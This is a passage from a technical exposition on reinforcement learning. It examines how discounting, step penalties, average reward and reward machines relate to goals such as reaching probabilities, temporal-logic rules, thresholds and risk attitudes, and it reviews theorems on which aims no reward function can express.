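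A goal can also be expressed with a step penalty, a reward of −1 for every step taken before the agent enters the goal set. Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, compared this penalty with the goal reward for robots that work near traps such as steep slopes or staircases. They assumed that reaching the goal matters most and travel time comes second. They proved that maximising the expected total reward under the step penalty, without a discount, gives a plan that is certain to reach the goal if such a plan exists. With a discount, neither reward guarantees this.

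The two-route example shows why the undiscounted step penalty works. Patient takes ten steps on average, so its value is −10. Quick falls into the trap one time in ten and then loses 1 at every step forever, so its value is minus infinity, however few steps it takes when it avoids the trap.

The guarantee requires that the penalty continue in the trap and that some policy reach the goal with certainty, and both conditions are easy to break. If the program ends the run when the robot falls down the stairs, quick takes one step and patient takes ten on average, so the agent prefers quick. If the penalty does continue but each patient try has a 1% chance of ending in the trap, patient reaches the goal with probability $0.1/0.11$, or about 0.909, which is still better than quick. But both policies then have a value of minus infinity, so the step penalty no longer distinguishes them.

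Discounting removes the infinity. A run that arrives on step $N$ has a total discounted penalty of

$$-(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma},$$

and a run that never arrives has a total of $-1/(1-\gamma)$, which is what the same formula gives for infinite $N$. Taking the expectation and writing $V_\gamma(\pi)$ for the value under the discounted goal reward, the value under the discounted step penalty is

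$$-\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,V_\gamma(\pi).$$

This is a constant plus a positive multiple of $V_\gamma(\pi)$, so the two discounted rewards rank all policies in the same order in every environment. At γ = 0.99, quick has a step-penalty value of −10.9, while patient has −9.2 when $q = 0.1$ and −50.3 when $q = 0.01$. As before, the agent correctly chooses patient in the first case and wrongly chooses quick in the second. The total penalty for staying in the trap forever is now only 100.

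### Discounting as a taste for risk

Koenig and Liu attribute the failure to the agent's attitude to risk, both in that paper and in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (2002). They argue that a discounting agent behaves as if it had a convex exponential utility function, which makes it optimistic in the face of uncertainty.

A utility function says how much each total reward is worth to the agent. Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, write out the connection. Take the utility of a total reward $w$ to be $b^w$ for some $b > 1$. The utility of a sum is then a product with one factor for each step:

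$$b^{\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_N} = b^{\,r_1}\, b^{\,r_2} \cdots b^{\,r_N} \times 1.$$

Each factor $b^{r_i}$ acts like a discount on a single reward of 1 at the goal. With a step penalty of $r_i = -1$, each factor is $1/b$, so arriving on step $N$ has utility $(1/b)^N$. An agent that discounts the goal reward by $\gamma$ therefore makes the same choices as one that doesn't discount its step penalties but assigns their total $w$ a utility of $b^w$, with $b = 1/\gamma$.

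The curve $b^w$ bends upwards, so the agent prefers a gamble to a sure outcome with the same average. For example, suppose one route always takes 11 steps, and another takes 1 or 21 steps with equal probability, which also averages 11. At γ = 0.9 the first route has utility 0.31 and the second 0.50, because the agent gains more from arriving early than it loses from arriving late.

A trap amounts to an infinite delay, so its utility is 0, which is only slightly less than that of a very long delay. If the wait on the safe route is likely to be long, the agent therefore loses little by risking the trap. As γ approaches 0, the agent's choice depends only on the best case. In the two-route example, it compares the chances of arriving on the first step, 0.9 and 0.1.

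When steps have different costs, discounting can stop an agent from reaching its goal even when there is no uncertainty. Suppose that standing still costs 1 per step and that a single action costing 15 takes the agent to its goal. At γ = 0.9, standing still forever has a discounted cost of 10, so the agent never moves. Without a discount, that cost is infinite and the agent goes to the goal. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which discounting causes an agent to miss its goal. They object that an arbitrary discount factor has little meaning in engineering, where costs stand for resources such as time or energy. They recommend using the true cost and ending the run at the goal, which keeps the total finite without a discount.

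### No discounted reward works in every environment

Alur and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the goal reward and the step penalty. If the designer has to choose the reward before knowing the transition probabilities, no reward, even one that uses the whole history, ensures that maximizing the discounted return also maximizes the probability of reaching the goal.

The proof uses an MDP much like the two-route example. A direct action reaches the goal with probability $c$ and otherwise leads to a dead end. A slow action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability $q$ at each step. The proof assumes that some reward and discount factor give the right policy for every $c$ and $q$, then shows that they give the wrong policy for some values of $c$ and $q$.

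1. Rescale the reward so that it always lies between 0 and 1. This doesn't change which policies are best.
2. Set $c = 1$ and $q = 0$. The direct action now always succeeds and the slow one never does. The total discounted reward of the direct run must therefore be higher than that of waiting for ever, by some amount $\varepsilon > 0$.
3. Choose a number of steps $t$ so large that $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma) \leq \varepsilon/2$. All rewards after the first $t$ steps add up to no more than this. The direct run would still win by $\varepsilon/2$ if the waiting run received the largest possible reward at every later step.
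4. Lower $c$ to just below 1, so that the direct action loses at most $\varepsilon/4$ of its value.
5. Raise $q$ to just above 0. Keep it so small that the probability of leaving the waiting state within $t$ steps, times the largest possible total $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most $\varepsilon/8$.
6. The direct action still has the higher value, by at least $\varepsilon/8$. But it now reaches the goal with probability $c < 1$, and the slow action reaches it with probability 1.

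Letting the reward depend on history doesn't remove this limitation. For the first $t$ steps, the history of a wait that will end is almost always identical to the history of one that won't. By the time the histories differ, the discount has made the remaining rewards too small to change the choice. Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof covers safety objectives.

The proof requires rewards with a fixed upper limit. A reward of $\gamma^{-(n-1)}$ for arriving on step $n$ would cancel the discount exactly and restore the reaching probability. This is equivalent to using an undiscounted goal reward, but it is less convenient because the reward grows without limit as $n$ increases. At γ = 0.99, the reward for arriving on step 1,001 would be about 23,000.

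### In one fixed environment, some discount factor works

The theorem assumes that the environment can change after the designer has chosen γ. If we instead fix a finite MDP first, every γ close enough to 1 gives the right answer.

For any fixed policy π, as γ rises towards 1, $\gamma^{N-1}$ rises towards 1 on each run that reaches the goal, so $V_\gamma(\pi)$ rises towards the reaching probability $p(\pi)$ and never exceeds it. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, and for each discount factor at least one of them is optimal. Let δ be the gap between the highest reaching probability among these policies and the next highest. Once a policy with the highest reaching probability has a discounted value within δ of that probability, no policy with a lower reaching probability can have a higher discounted value. Economists and control theorists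 call a policy Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ from some point up to 1.

A discount factor in this range also breaks ties between policies that are equally likely to reach the goal. For γ near 1, $\gamma^{N-1}$ is approximately $1-(1-\gamma)(N-1)$, so the value is close to the reaching probability minus a small penalty for the time that successful runs take. The agent first maximises the probability of success and then saves time, which rules out waiting forever and the aimless wandering on Frozen Lake.

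A designer who doesn't know the environment exactly may know enough to pick γ. In the two-route example, knowing that $q$ is at least 0.01 is enough to make 0.999 a safe choice. In larger processes, a lower bound on the individual probabilities helps much less. Suppose the patient route requires 20 heads in a row from a fair coin, with a fresh start after each tail. Every probability is one half, but the agent needs about 2.1 million tosses on average. To make patient beat quick, the clock would have to allow about 19 million steps, so γ would have to be about 0.99999995.

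The same dependence on unknown probabilities arises for richer goals, such as temporal rules. Alur and colleagues review methods that translate these rules into discounted or averaged rewards on a modified MDP. The methods are correct once a parameter is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the transition probabilities. In practice, people set the parameter to a large default value.

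### Leaving the wait undiscounted

One repair is to delete the risky options before discounting. Koenig and Liu propose a "selective state-deletion method" that eliminates the trapping problem and works with standard planners. In the two-route example, deleting every action that could make the goal less than certain removes quick, so any γ leads to patient. This requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. But this kind of deletion does not help when no route is certain.

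Another repair is to discount only where the agent receives a reward. For a goal that the agent needs to reach once, this means no discount before the goal, which restores the undiscounted goal reward and its exact reaching probabilities. However, the value equation again has many solutions, and the agent may again wait forever.

The idea is more interesting for goals that the agent must visit again and again, such as a charging station. Alur and colleagues mention a method that uses a discount factor below 1 on some steps and applies no discount on steps whose reward is zero. We can see how this works by giving a reward of $1-\gamma$ at each visit and discounting only at visits. A run with $K$ visits then has the total

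$$(1-\gamma)(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{K-1}) = 1 - \gamma^K.$$

A run that returns to the goal forever scores 1 no matter how long it takes between visits, so delay no longer matters. But a run with many visits scores almost as much as a run with infinitely many. At γ = 0.99, a policy that makes 1,000 visits and then never returns scores 0.99996, while a policy that returns forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise never visits scores only 0.9. A larger γ would correct this case, but how large it must be again depends on the environment.

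Discount factors that vary in this way are less unusual than they look, and they follow from some axioms about preferences. Alur and colleagues show how to reduce them to a single discount factor by building the random clock into the MDP. They keep the largest factor, $\gamma_{\max}$, and add a sink with no reward. From a state with factor $\gamma(s)$, the run enters the sink with probability $1-\gamma(s)/\gamma_{\max}$. They multiply the rewards on all other transitions by $\gamma_{\max}/\gamma(s)$, which keeps the value of every policy unchanged. A simulator can make these changes without access to the transition probabilities.

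### Using the average reward

An average-reward objective needs no discount factor. Alur and colleagues translate a reaching goal into a two-stage reward machine that gives 0 per step until the goal is reached and 1 per step forever after. If a run reaches the goal on step $n$, its average reward over $T$ steps is about $(T-n)/T$, which tends to 1 as $T$ grows. If it never reaches the goal, the average is 0. The expected long-run average therefore equals the probability of reaching the goal, for every policy and every set of transition probabilities. Swapping the two rewards gives the probability of staying safe.

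In the two-route example, patient scores 1 and quick 0.9 for any $q$ above zero. This result requires an infinite horizon. In a finite run with $q = 0.01$, patient needs 990 steps to overtake quick in time spent at the goal, instead of the earlier 90. Averaging over only a fixed number of steps would bring the threshold back in another form.

The average reward also ignores any finite delay, whereas discounting penalizes delay too heavily. A policy that wastes a million steps before trying the patient route has the same average reward as one that tries it immediately.

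A simple translation into rewards fails when the agent must visit a goal infinitely often. Alur and colleagues prove that no machine that reads only labels can express "visit the charging station infinitely often" through its average reward. If a machine gives 1 for each step at the station, a robot that returns every thousand steps forever averages 0.001. A robot that takes a risky route, with a 0.9 probability of parking at the station permanently, averages 0.9 in expectation. The second robot scores higher, although only the first is certain to meet the goal.

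The proof extends this to every such machine. A machine has finitely many stages, so a long enough series of identical labels makes it repeat a cycle. Every cycle it repeats while the robot stays at the station must have a higher average reward than every cycle it repeats while the robot stays away, or the machine would fail in an environment that offers just those two futures. Because there are finitely many cycles, there is a smallest gap between the averages of the two kinds. Suppose the robot keeps returning to the station forever, but so rarely that its average reward is within half that gap of the average for staying away. A gamble that leads to permanent parking with probability just below 1 then scores higher than rare visits that are certain to continue.

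### Richer temporal goals

This left open whether a machine built for one particular set of states and actions could do better. Alur and colleagues posed that question for every goal in linear temporal logic, a language for rules built from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) translate all such goals, and all ω-regular ones, to average reward without using the transition probabilities.

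They first show that the machine needs memory. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. It can stay on the road, or drive to the station and then return to the road. A run that visits once and then stays on the road has the same long-run average reward as a run that never visits, because both averages equal the reward for staying on the road. No reward on single transitions can separate the two, even if the designer knows the environment completely. A machine that counts "none", "one" and "several" visits solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is "one".

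For the general translation, Le and colleagues use the same pairing with an automaton as before. In it, almost every successful run ends up in a group of states where the agent can keep satisfying the rule. Giving a reward of 1 for every step inside such a group doesn't work, because the agent can stay in the group without satisfying the rule. If the rule is to visit the station infinitely often, for example, the group may contain both the station and the road outside. An agent that stays on the road for ever would receive full reward without ever visiting the station.

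The method chooses one action for each state in the group so that an agent that follows these actions satisfies the rule. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows them and stops if the agent deviates. This avoids the earlier impossibility result because the agent receives 1 on every step of the prescribed round trip, so the reward is the same whether the trip visits the station rarely or often.

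This construction requires knowing which transitions are possible. To remove that requirement, Le and colleagues make the machine record every transition the agent has seen so far. The machine computes the groups and prescribed actions from that record and revises them when a new transition appears. An agent that has lost its reward by deviating can regain it after such a discovery. Keeping the record makes the machine larger, because the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of transitions. If the designer can list the possible transitions in advance, a machine about as large as the automaton is enough.

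The translation does not preserve the ranking of all policies. A policy that satisfies the rule with certainty but takes a different round trip from the prescribed one may have an average reward of 0. Le and colleagues prove that no policy's average reward exceeds its probability of satisfying the rule, and that the highest average reward equals the highest probability. Every policy that maximizes the average reward therefore also maximizes the probability of satisfying the rule. A policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum also satisfies the rule with a probability within 0.01 of the maximum, which matters when an algorithm finds only a nearly optimal policy.

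Le and colleagues present this as the answer to the open problem, and in substance it is, but their machines are slightly more powerful than the ones in the original question. The machines Alur and colleagues define update their memory using only the next state, although their rewards can depend on the action. The new machines also use the action to update their memory, and the construction relies on this to detect deviations. The result therefore doesn't settle the question for the weaker machines. The difference matters little to a designer, who can add the last action to the state without knowing any transition probabilities.

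To find a policy for the average reward, Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round $k$ their algorithm uses $\gamma = 1 - 1/k$, and the required accuracy increases with $k$. With probability 1, every policy from some round onwards is best for the average reward. In the two-route example, exact solutions would switch from quick to patient in round 82 when $q = 0.1$ and in round 892 when $q = 0.01$. The designer can't tell from the algorithm when it has passed that round, which is one of the limits on learning such goals from samples.

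## Objectives about probabilities that no reward function reproduces

Some aims about probabilities have no equivalent reward function, even if the designer knows the environment completely. An example is "use quick as often as possible, but reach the goal with probability at least 0.95". Adding memory or adjusting the discount factor does not help, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities of histories and the ranking this aim gives is not.

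### The linearity test

Suppose an aim attaches a number $f(h)$ to every history $h$ and ranks policies by its expected value:

$$F(\pi) = \sum_h \Pr\nolimits_\pi(h)\, f(h).$$

Every reward has this form, even one that depends on the whole history. So does the probability of reaching the goal, with $f(h) = 1$ for histories that enter the goal set and $f(h) = 0$ for the rest.

A reward on states and actions has to meet a further condition. Let $m_\pi(s,a)$ be the visit frequency of a state and action, counted here as a discounted total. Skalse and Abate write the value of a policy as

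$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, m_\pi(s,a),$$

so the value must also be linear in the visit frequencies. If only the ranking matters, any increasing function of such a value will do. The square of the reaching probability is not linear, for instance, but it ranks policies in the same order as the reaching probability itself.

The easiest way to apply the test is to mix two policies. Before the run starts, the agent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability $\lambda$, then follows policy $A$ after heads and policy $B$ after tails. The probability of each history is then a weighted average, and so is the value:

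$$F(\text{mixture}) = \lambda F(A) + (1-\lambda) F(B).$$

A weighted average cannot exceed both of the numbers it averages. If $\lambda$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the mixture can be a best policy only if $A$ and $B$ are both best policies. So no reward can make a mixture of two different policies the only best one.

Some reasonable aims favour a mixture. Suppose a robot can carry medicine to only one of two villages, and the designer wants to maximise the smaller of the two delivery probabilities. Always choosing the same village gives 0, while choosing by a fair coin flip gives 0.5. No reward function ranks the coin flip above both fixed choices.

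### A limit on the chance of failure

In the two-route example, a run uses quick at most once, because quick always leads out of the start. Let $y$ be the probability that a run ever uses it. An agent that otherwise keeps trying patient fails only if quick fails, so it reaches the goal with probability $1 - 0.1y$. This meets the requirement of at least 0.95 only if $y$ is at most 0.5.

An even mixture of always-quick and always-patient reaches this limit exactly. It uses quick with probability 0.5 and succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.95$. The agent can get the same two probabilities by choosing quick with probability 1/11 at every visit to the start.

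Any reward that made the even mixture a best policy would also make always-quick a best policy, but always-quick succeeds with probability only 0.9. Such a reward therefore fails even the weakest standard we considered, that every best policy for the reward should be best for the aim. This also holds for rewards that depend on the whole history.

We can see the failure by trying to put a price on the trap. Let the agent receive 1 for using quick and lose $c$ on entering the trap. Without a discount, the value of a policy is

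$$y - 0.1\,c\,y = (1 - 0.1c)\,y.$$

The agent should always use quick if $c$ is below 10 and never use it if $c$ is above 10. If $c$ is exactly 10, every policy has value 0, so the even mixture is optimal, but so is every other policy.

Adding information to the state allows two workarounds. The policy "seven patient tries, then quick" uses quick in 47.8% of runs and succeeds with probability 0.952, nearly as good as the mixture. A reward can single out this policy if the state counts the tries. The designer could also record a coin toss in the state, then penalise quick after tails and patient after heads. But the designer must already know the desired policy to write either reward.

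### The axioms behind a reward

A more general account starts from preferences. Bowling and colleagues consider a preference between distributions over finite histories, before fixing any environment. They write $A \succsim B$ if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $A \sim B$ if the two are equally good. The preference must satisfy five axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
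2. Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
3. Independence: mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same third distribution $C$, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

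The first four are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem. They hold exactly when the expected value of some utility $u(h)$ on histories gives the ranking. Such a utility already yields a reward that depends on the history, because the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in $u$.

The fifth axiom makes it possible to compute the reward from the latest step alone. Write $t \cdot A$ for a step $t$ followed by $A$. The axiom compares two mixtures:

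$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

In terms of utilities, this means that $u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$. The factor $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1, so an earlier step can shrink the difference in utility between two futures but cannot reverse it.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ for each step such that

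$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

with $u = 0$ for the empty history. To get from the axioms to this equation, let $B$ be the empty history and define $r(t)$ as the utility of the single step $t$. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

A reward function can reproduce the probability of reaching a goal if the discount can vary between steps. A step that enters the goal has reward 1 and discount 0, and every other step has reward 0 and discount 1. The total reward is then 1 if the goal is reached and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of reaching the goal. The goal doesn't need to be absorbing, because the zero discount cancels all later rewards.

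Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the rewards and discounts from comparisons between short histories. It computes the discount of a step from the utility of taking that step twice, as $\gamma(t) = u(t\cdot t)/u(t) - 1$. When the utility is the probability of reaching the goal, this formula gives 0/0 on ordinary steps. The designer can instead compare reaching the goal now with taking the ordinary step first and then reaching the goal. These are equally good, so the discount is 1.

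*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) also arrives at discounts that vary with the state and action. In its example, an agent walks forever along a cliff on a low, middle or high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively. The agent can jump down but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to routes that change paths, then looks for a reward function on three states that reproduces all the utilities. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, matching the utilities of the best routes gives the low and middle paths values of −30 and −20, which reverses their order. A similar failure occurs at every fixed discount factor below 1.

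Pitis allows the discount on some steps to exceed 1, provided that discounting eventually sets in. This condition excludes the exact probability of reaching the goal if the agent can wait forever, because waiting is then not discounted. Pitis also proves that a reward with a fixed discount factor can still match the utility of the best policy. The mismatch affects only the other policies, so its importance depends on whether the designer needs to rank all of them.

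### Comparing policies that run for ever

The axioms of Bowling and colleagues concern finite histories, so comparing policies that never stop requires a further rule. Under this rule, one policy is at least as good as another if, for every $n$ from some point onwards, the histories it has produced after $n$ steps are at least as good as the other's. For a reaching goal, this is almost the "overtaking" comparison described earlier.

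When two policies are equally likely to reach the goal eventually, the rule ranks the faster one higher. Suppose the agent again has the extra action "wait", which leaves it at the start. "Always patient" and "wait once, then always patient" both reach the goal with probability 1, but "always patient" is more likely to have reached it by any given deadline, so the rule ranks it higher.

It can also leave two policies unranked. Suppose one agent tries patient on steps 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, and waits on the other steps. Another tries it on steps 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11 and so on. Each policy is ahead infinitely often, so neither is eventually at least as good as the other. A designer who cares only about the probability of reaching the goal would call them equal.

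### Which axioms the failing aims break

| Aim | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|
| succeed with probability at least 0.95, with no credit for more | independence |
| use quick as often as possible, with a success probability of at least 0.95 | independence and continuity |
| maximise the success probability first, then the chance of arriving within ten steps | continuity |
| allow no chance of disaster, then maximise expected utility | independence and continuity |
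| visit a petrol station exactly once | temporal γ-indifference |

The plain threshold violates independence. Always-patient succeeds with probability 1 and the even mixture with 0.95, so both meet the threshold and count as equally good. Independence requires them to remain equally good when half of the runs of each are replaced with always-quick runs. But this replacement lowers the success probabilities to 0.95 and 0.925, and only the first meets the threshold.

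With the constraint on quick, the same replacement reverses the preference. The even mixture is better than always-patient because it uses quick more often, but after the replacement, the policy built from the even mixture violates the constraint, so the one built from always-patient is better. The constraint also breaks continuity. Any mixture of the even mixture with always-quick, however small the share of always-quick, succeeds less than 95% of the time and is worse than always-patient. The even mixture alone is better than always-patient, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as always-patient. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained MDPs, where the aim is to maximise one expected total subject to limits on others.

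Strict priority fails in the same way. Always-patient and "wait ten steps, then always patient" both succeed with certainty, but always-patient is better on the tie-break. Mixing in any chance of always-quick lowers the success probability, which makes the result worse than both. Strict priority does satisfy independence, because each of the two probabilities is linear on its own. Planners often give reaching the goal priority over cost, so this failure is common in practice.

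The zero-risk aim comes from *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023). It ranks any policy with a chance of disaster below every policy with none, and it ranks risky policies only by how likely the disaster is. If one safe policy is better than another, mixing the same chance of disaster into both makes them equally good, which violates independence. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that a problem can have optimal policies, and equations for finding them step by step, even if no reward expresses its goal.

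The petrol station aim fails for a different reason. A future with one visit is better than a future with none if the car has not yet visited the station, but worse if it has just visited. No discount between 0 and 1 can reverse an order, but adding a counter to the state solves the problem, as it did earlier. The four other aims in the table are not linear in the probabilities of whole histories, so no reward function reproduces them even if the state records more of the history.

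### Several objectives at once

Suppose a policy has values $J_1, \dots, J_k$ under $k$ different rewards, and some rule ranks policies by these $k$ numbers. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward on the same states, with the same discount factor, can produce the same ranking only if a sum of the original rewards with fixed weights also produces it.

In the proof, the single reward's value can depend on the policy only through $J_1, \dots, J_k$, so any change in visit frequencies that leaves all $k$ values the same must also leave the single value the same. Since the single value is linear in the visit frequencies, it must be a weighted sum of the $k$ values. Skalse and Abate compare this to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

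The result applies to four rules: strict priority, maximising the lowest value, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one value subject to a limit on another. No reward function is equivalent to any of these rules, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy satisfies. A designer who adds up rewards for speed, safety and energy therefore sets fixed rates of exchange between them, intentionally or not.

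### Attitudes to risk

A person might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11. Economists describe this preference by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a logarithm, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot build that curve into a new reward if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the new reward must rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order as the old one. Under these conditions, the new total is the old total multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so it leads to the same choices under risk.

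The theorem is consistent with the equivalence between a discounted goal reward and an exponential utility, because that equivalence changes the discount factor and uses a step penalty that stops at the goal, while the theorem keeps the discount factor fixed and covers all sequences. A suitable reward may still exist in a particular environment, where many sequences are impossible. Skalse and Abate object that finding it takes detailed knowledge of that environment and that the reward would not carry over to another.

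Memory often helps with risk, as it did when the agent had to reach a target total. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to add 0 or 1. It tries to maximize the mean total minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Once the penalty's weight exceeds 2, the best plan is to add the opposite of the first result, so that the total is always 1. A policy that cannot remember the first result cannot do this. They attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and propose enlarging the state.

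A variance penalty also violates the independence axiom. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the penalty's weight is 3. Certain success then scores 1 and certain failure scores 0, but a 50% chance of each scores $0.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = -0.25$. Mixing certain failure with certain success therefore gives a lower score than certain failure alone. A larger state can reproduce the best policy in the earlier example, but it can't reproduce this ranking.

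### Remaining able to do something

Skalse and Abate also study modal tasks, which are instructions about what the agent could do. Under the instruction "always be able to return to the start", the highest probability of returning, over all the policies the agent might follow from then on, must always be above zero, but the agent need not return.

In a known environment, the designer can list the states with no way back and penalise entering them, but no single reward function can do this in every environment. Suppose a robot enters a room and stays there forever. In one building the door remains unlocked, and in another it locks behind the robot. The history of states and actions is the same in both buildings, so every reward function gives the robot the same total, even though it violates the instruction only where the door locks.

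Skalse and Abate call a modal task vacuous if some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in all environments. Their theorem states that no reward does so for a non-vacuous task, which is true by definition. It therefore adds little to examples like the locked door, which show that useful instructions are non-vacuous. Skalse and Abate argue that a designer might want such instructions because they are more robust. If a simulator underestimates some danger, an agent trained to avoid states close to the danger has a margin of safety in the real world.

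### How much each way of stating an aim can express

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including rewards, temporal logic, reward machines and arbitrary rankings. One way can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce all the rankings of policies that the other can. They determine whether the first can express the second for all 289 ordered pairs, but consider only policies that depend on the current state alone.

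The aims in this section fall at different levels of their scheme:

| Aim | Discounted reward on steps | Expected value of a number attached to each history | Any number attached to each policy | Bare ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reaching probability | no | yes | yes | yes |
| threshold on that probability | no | no | yes | yes |
| strict priority | no | no | no | yes |

The top row is marked "no" because no discounted reward reproduces the full ranking of policies, even though a discount factor close enough to 1 gives the right best policy in any one finite environment. Subramani and colleagues show that a discounted value always changes continuously as the policy changes, whereas the probability of reaching the goal can jump. Suppose the agent chooses patient with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and waits otherwise. It reaches the goal with probability 1 for every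 positive $\varepsilon$ and with probability 0 at $\varepsilon = 0$. To reproduce this ranking, a discounted value would have to be the same for every positive $\varepsilon$ and lower at $\varepsilon = 0$, which is impossible because it would have to jump there. This argument applies even if the designer knows the environment.

Subramani and colleagues show that a probability threshold cannot be expressed even by assigning a number to each whole history. If histories with some outcome receive higher numbers, the agent gains by making that outcome more likely, even after its probability has passed the threshold.

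When an objective ranks policies by one probability and uses a second only to break ties, there may be no numerical score that gives the same ranking. Such a score would need a separate interval for each possible value of the first probability, to leave room for the tie-break. These intervals can't overlap, so each contains a different rational number, and there can be only countably many of them. But the first probability may take uncountably many values.

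Other formalisms have their own limitations. A formula in temporal logic is either true or false of a run, so it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. An average reward ignores any finite delay. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are generally too hard to optimise, so a designer can't simply choose the most expressive one.

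### Checking whether a particular task has a reward

A designer with a specific task in a known environment can check whether any reward function expresses that task. Abel and colleagues consider tasks given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. They prove that some tasks of each type cannot be expressed by any reward on states and actions. They also give algorithms that find a reward or report that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description.

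For a set of acceptable deterministic policies, the algorithm works as follows:

1. List the "fringe", the policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one action.
2. Compute the visit frequencies of all the acceptable policies and all the fringe policies.
3. Treat the reward for each state as an unknown number. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every fringe policy to have a value lower by at least $\varepsilon$.
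4. Make $\varepsilon$ as large as possible. If it is positive, return the reward. Otherwise, report that no reward exists.

Values are linear in the unknown rewards, so the last two steps form a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Checking the fringe is enough because a policy is optimal if no single change of action improves it.

The algorithm returns failure on an environment with two states and two actions where the acceptable policies are the ones that choose a different action in each state. If both of these policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so choosing the same action in both states is optimal too. The objective "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for the same reason. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom, and adding the chosen direction to the state removes the failure.

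In another of Abel and colleagues' examples of a task that no reward function can express, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. The policies produce identical histories, so every reward function gives them the same value. This seems a fair reason to reject the task rather than the use of a reward function.

They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting produced some sets that no reward function could express, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets aren't typical of what designers ask for, so these proportions don't measure how often the problem arises in practice.

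The algorithm can also search for a single reward that works in several given environments. Abel and colleagues prove that such a reward may not exist even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a geometric version of the test. Each policy's visit frequencies are a point in space, and a reward with one cut-off value divides that space with a flat surface. Such a reward can separate the good policies from the bad ones exactly when no mixture of good policies has the same visit frequencies as a mixture of bad ones. The even mixture fails this condition because it is a mixture of always-quick and always-patient, which are both worse.

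Several reward functions, each with a lower limit on its expected return, can together separate the good policies from the bad ones if no bad policy has the same visit frequencies as a mixture of good ones. Miura solves the two-state problem this way. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of times the agent takes the second action is 0 if it never takes it and 10 if it always does. Requiring this number to be at least 2 and at most 8 leaves only the two acceptable deterministic policies. For deterministic policies, such limits always exist, provided no good policy has the same visit frequencies as a bad one.

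### Irrational aims or ordinary requirements

Researchers disagree about what these failures mean. Bowling and colleagues treat the axioms as conditions on what can count as a goal, and they say that constrained MDPs do not always fit this notion of a goal. Their case for independence rests on the intuition that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should still prefer the apple on heads when a coin flip gives chocolate on tails.

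With a threshold, it also matters when the probability of success is measured. Suppose the agent tosses its coin for the even mixture and the coin selects quick. Its chance of success is then only 0.9. If the designer applies the 0.95 requirement after the toss, the agent is not allowed to use quick and has to toss again. The agent can follow the mixture only if the requirement applies to the probability before the toss, which also counts the runs in which the coin selects the other option.

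Skalse and Abate consider such objectives useful in many practical situations and conclude that careful reward design is sometimes not enough. A limit on failures is easy to defend if it applies to a fleet. A company that makes 1,000 deliveries and accepts 50 expected failures can send 500 robots by each of two routes. It can reasonably prefer this mix to using either route alone because it is ranking whole fleets, and a coin flip only decides which group each robot joins.

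A third response is to enlarge the state. Pitis shows a general way to do this, which treats two histories as the same state only if they end in the same place and leave the agent with the same preferences over what to do next. The new set of states may be infinite even if the original was finite. Enlarging the state handles aims that depend on the past, as in the petrol station example, but a limit on the probability of failure remains non-linear however much the agent remembers.

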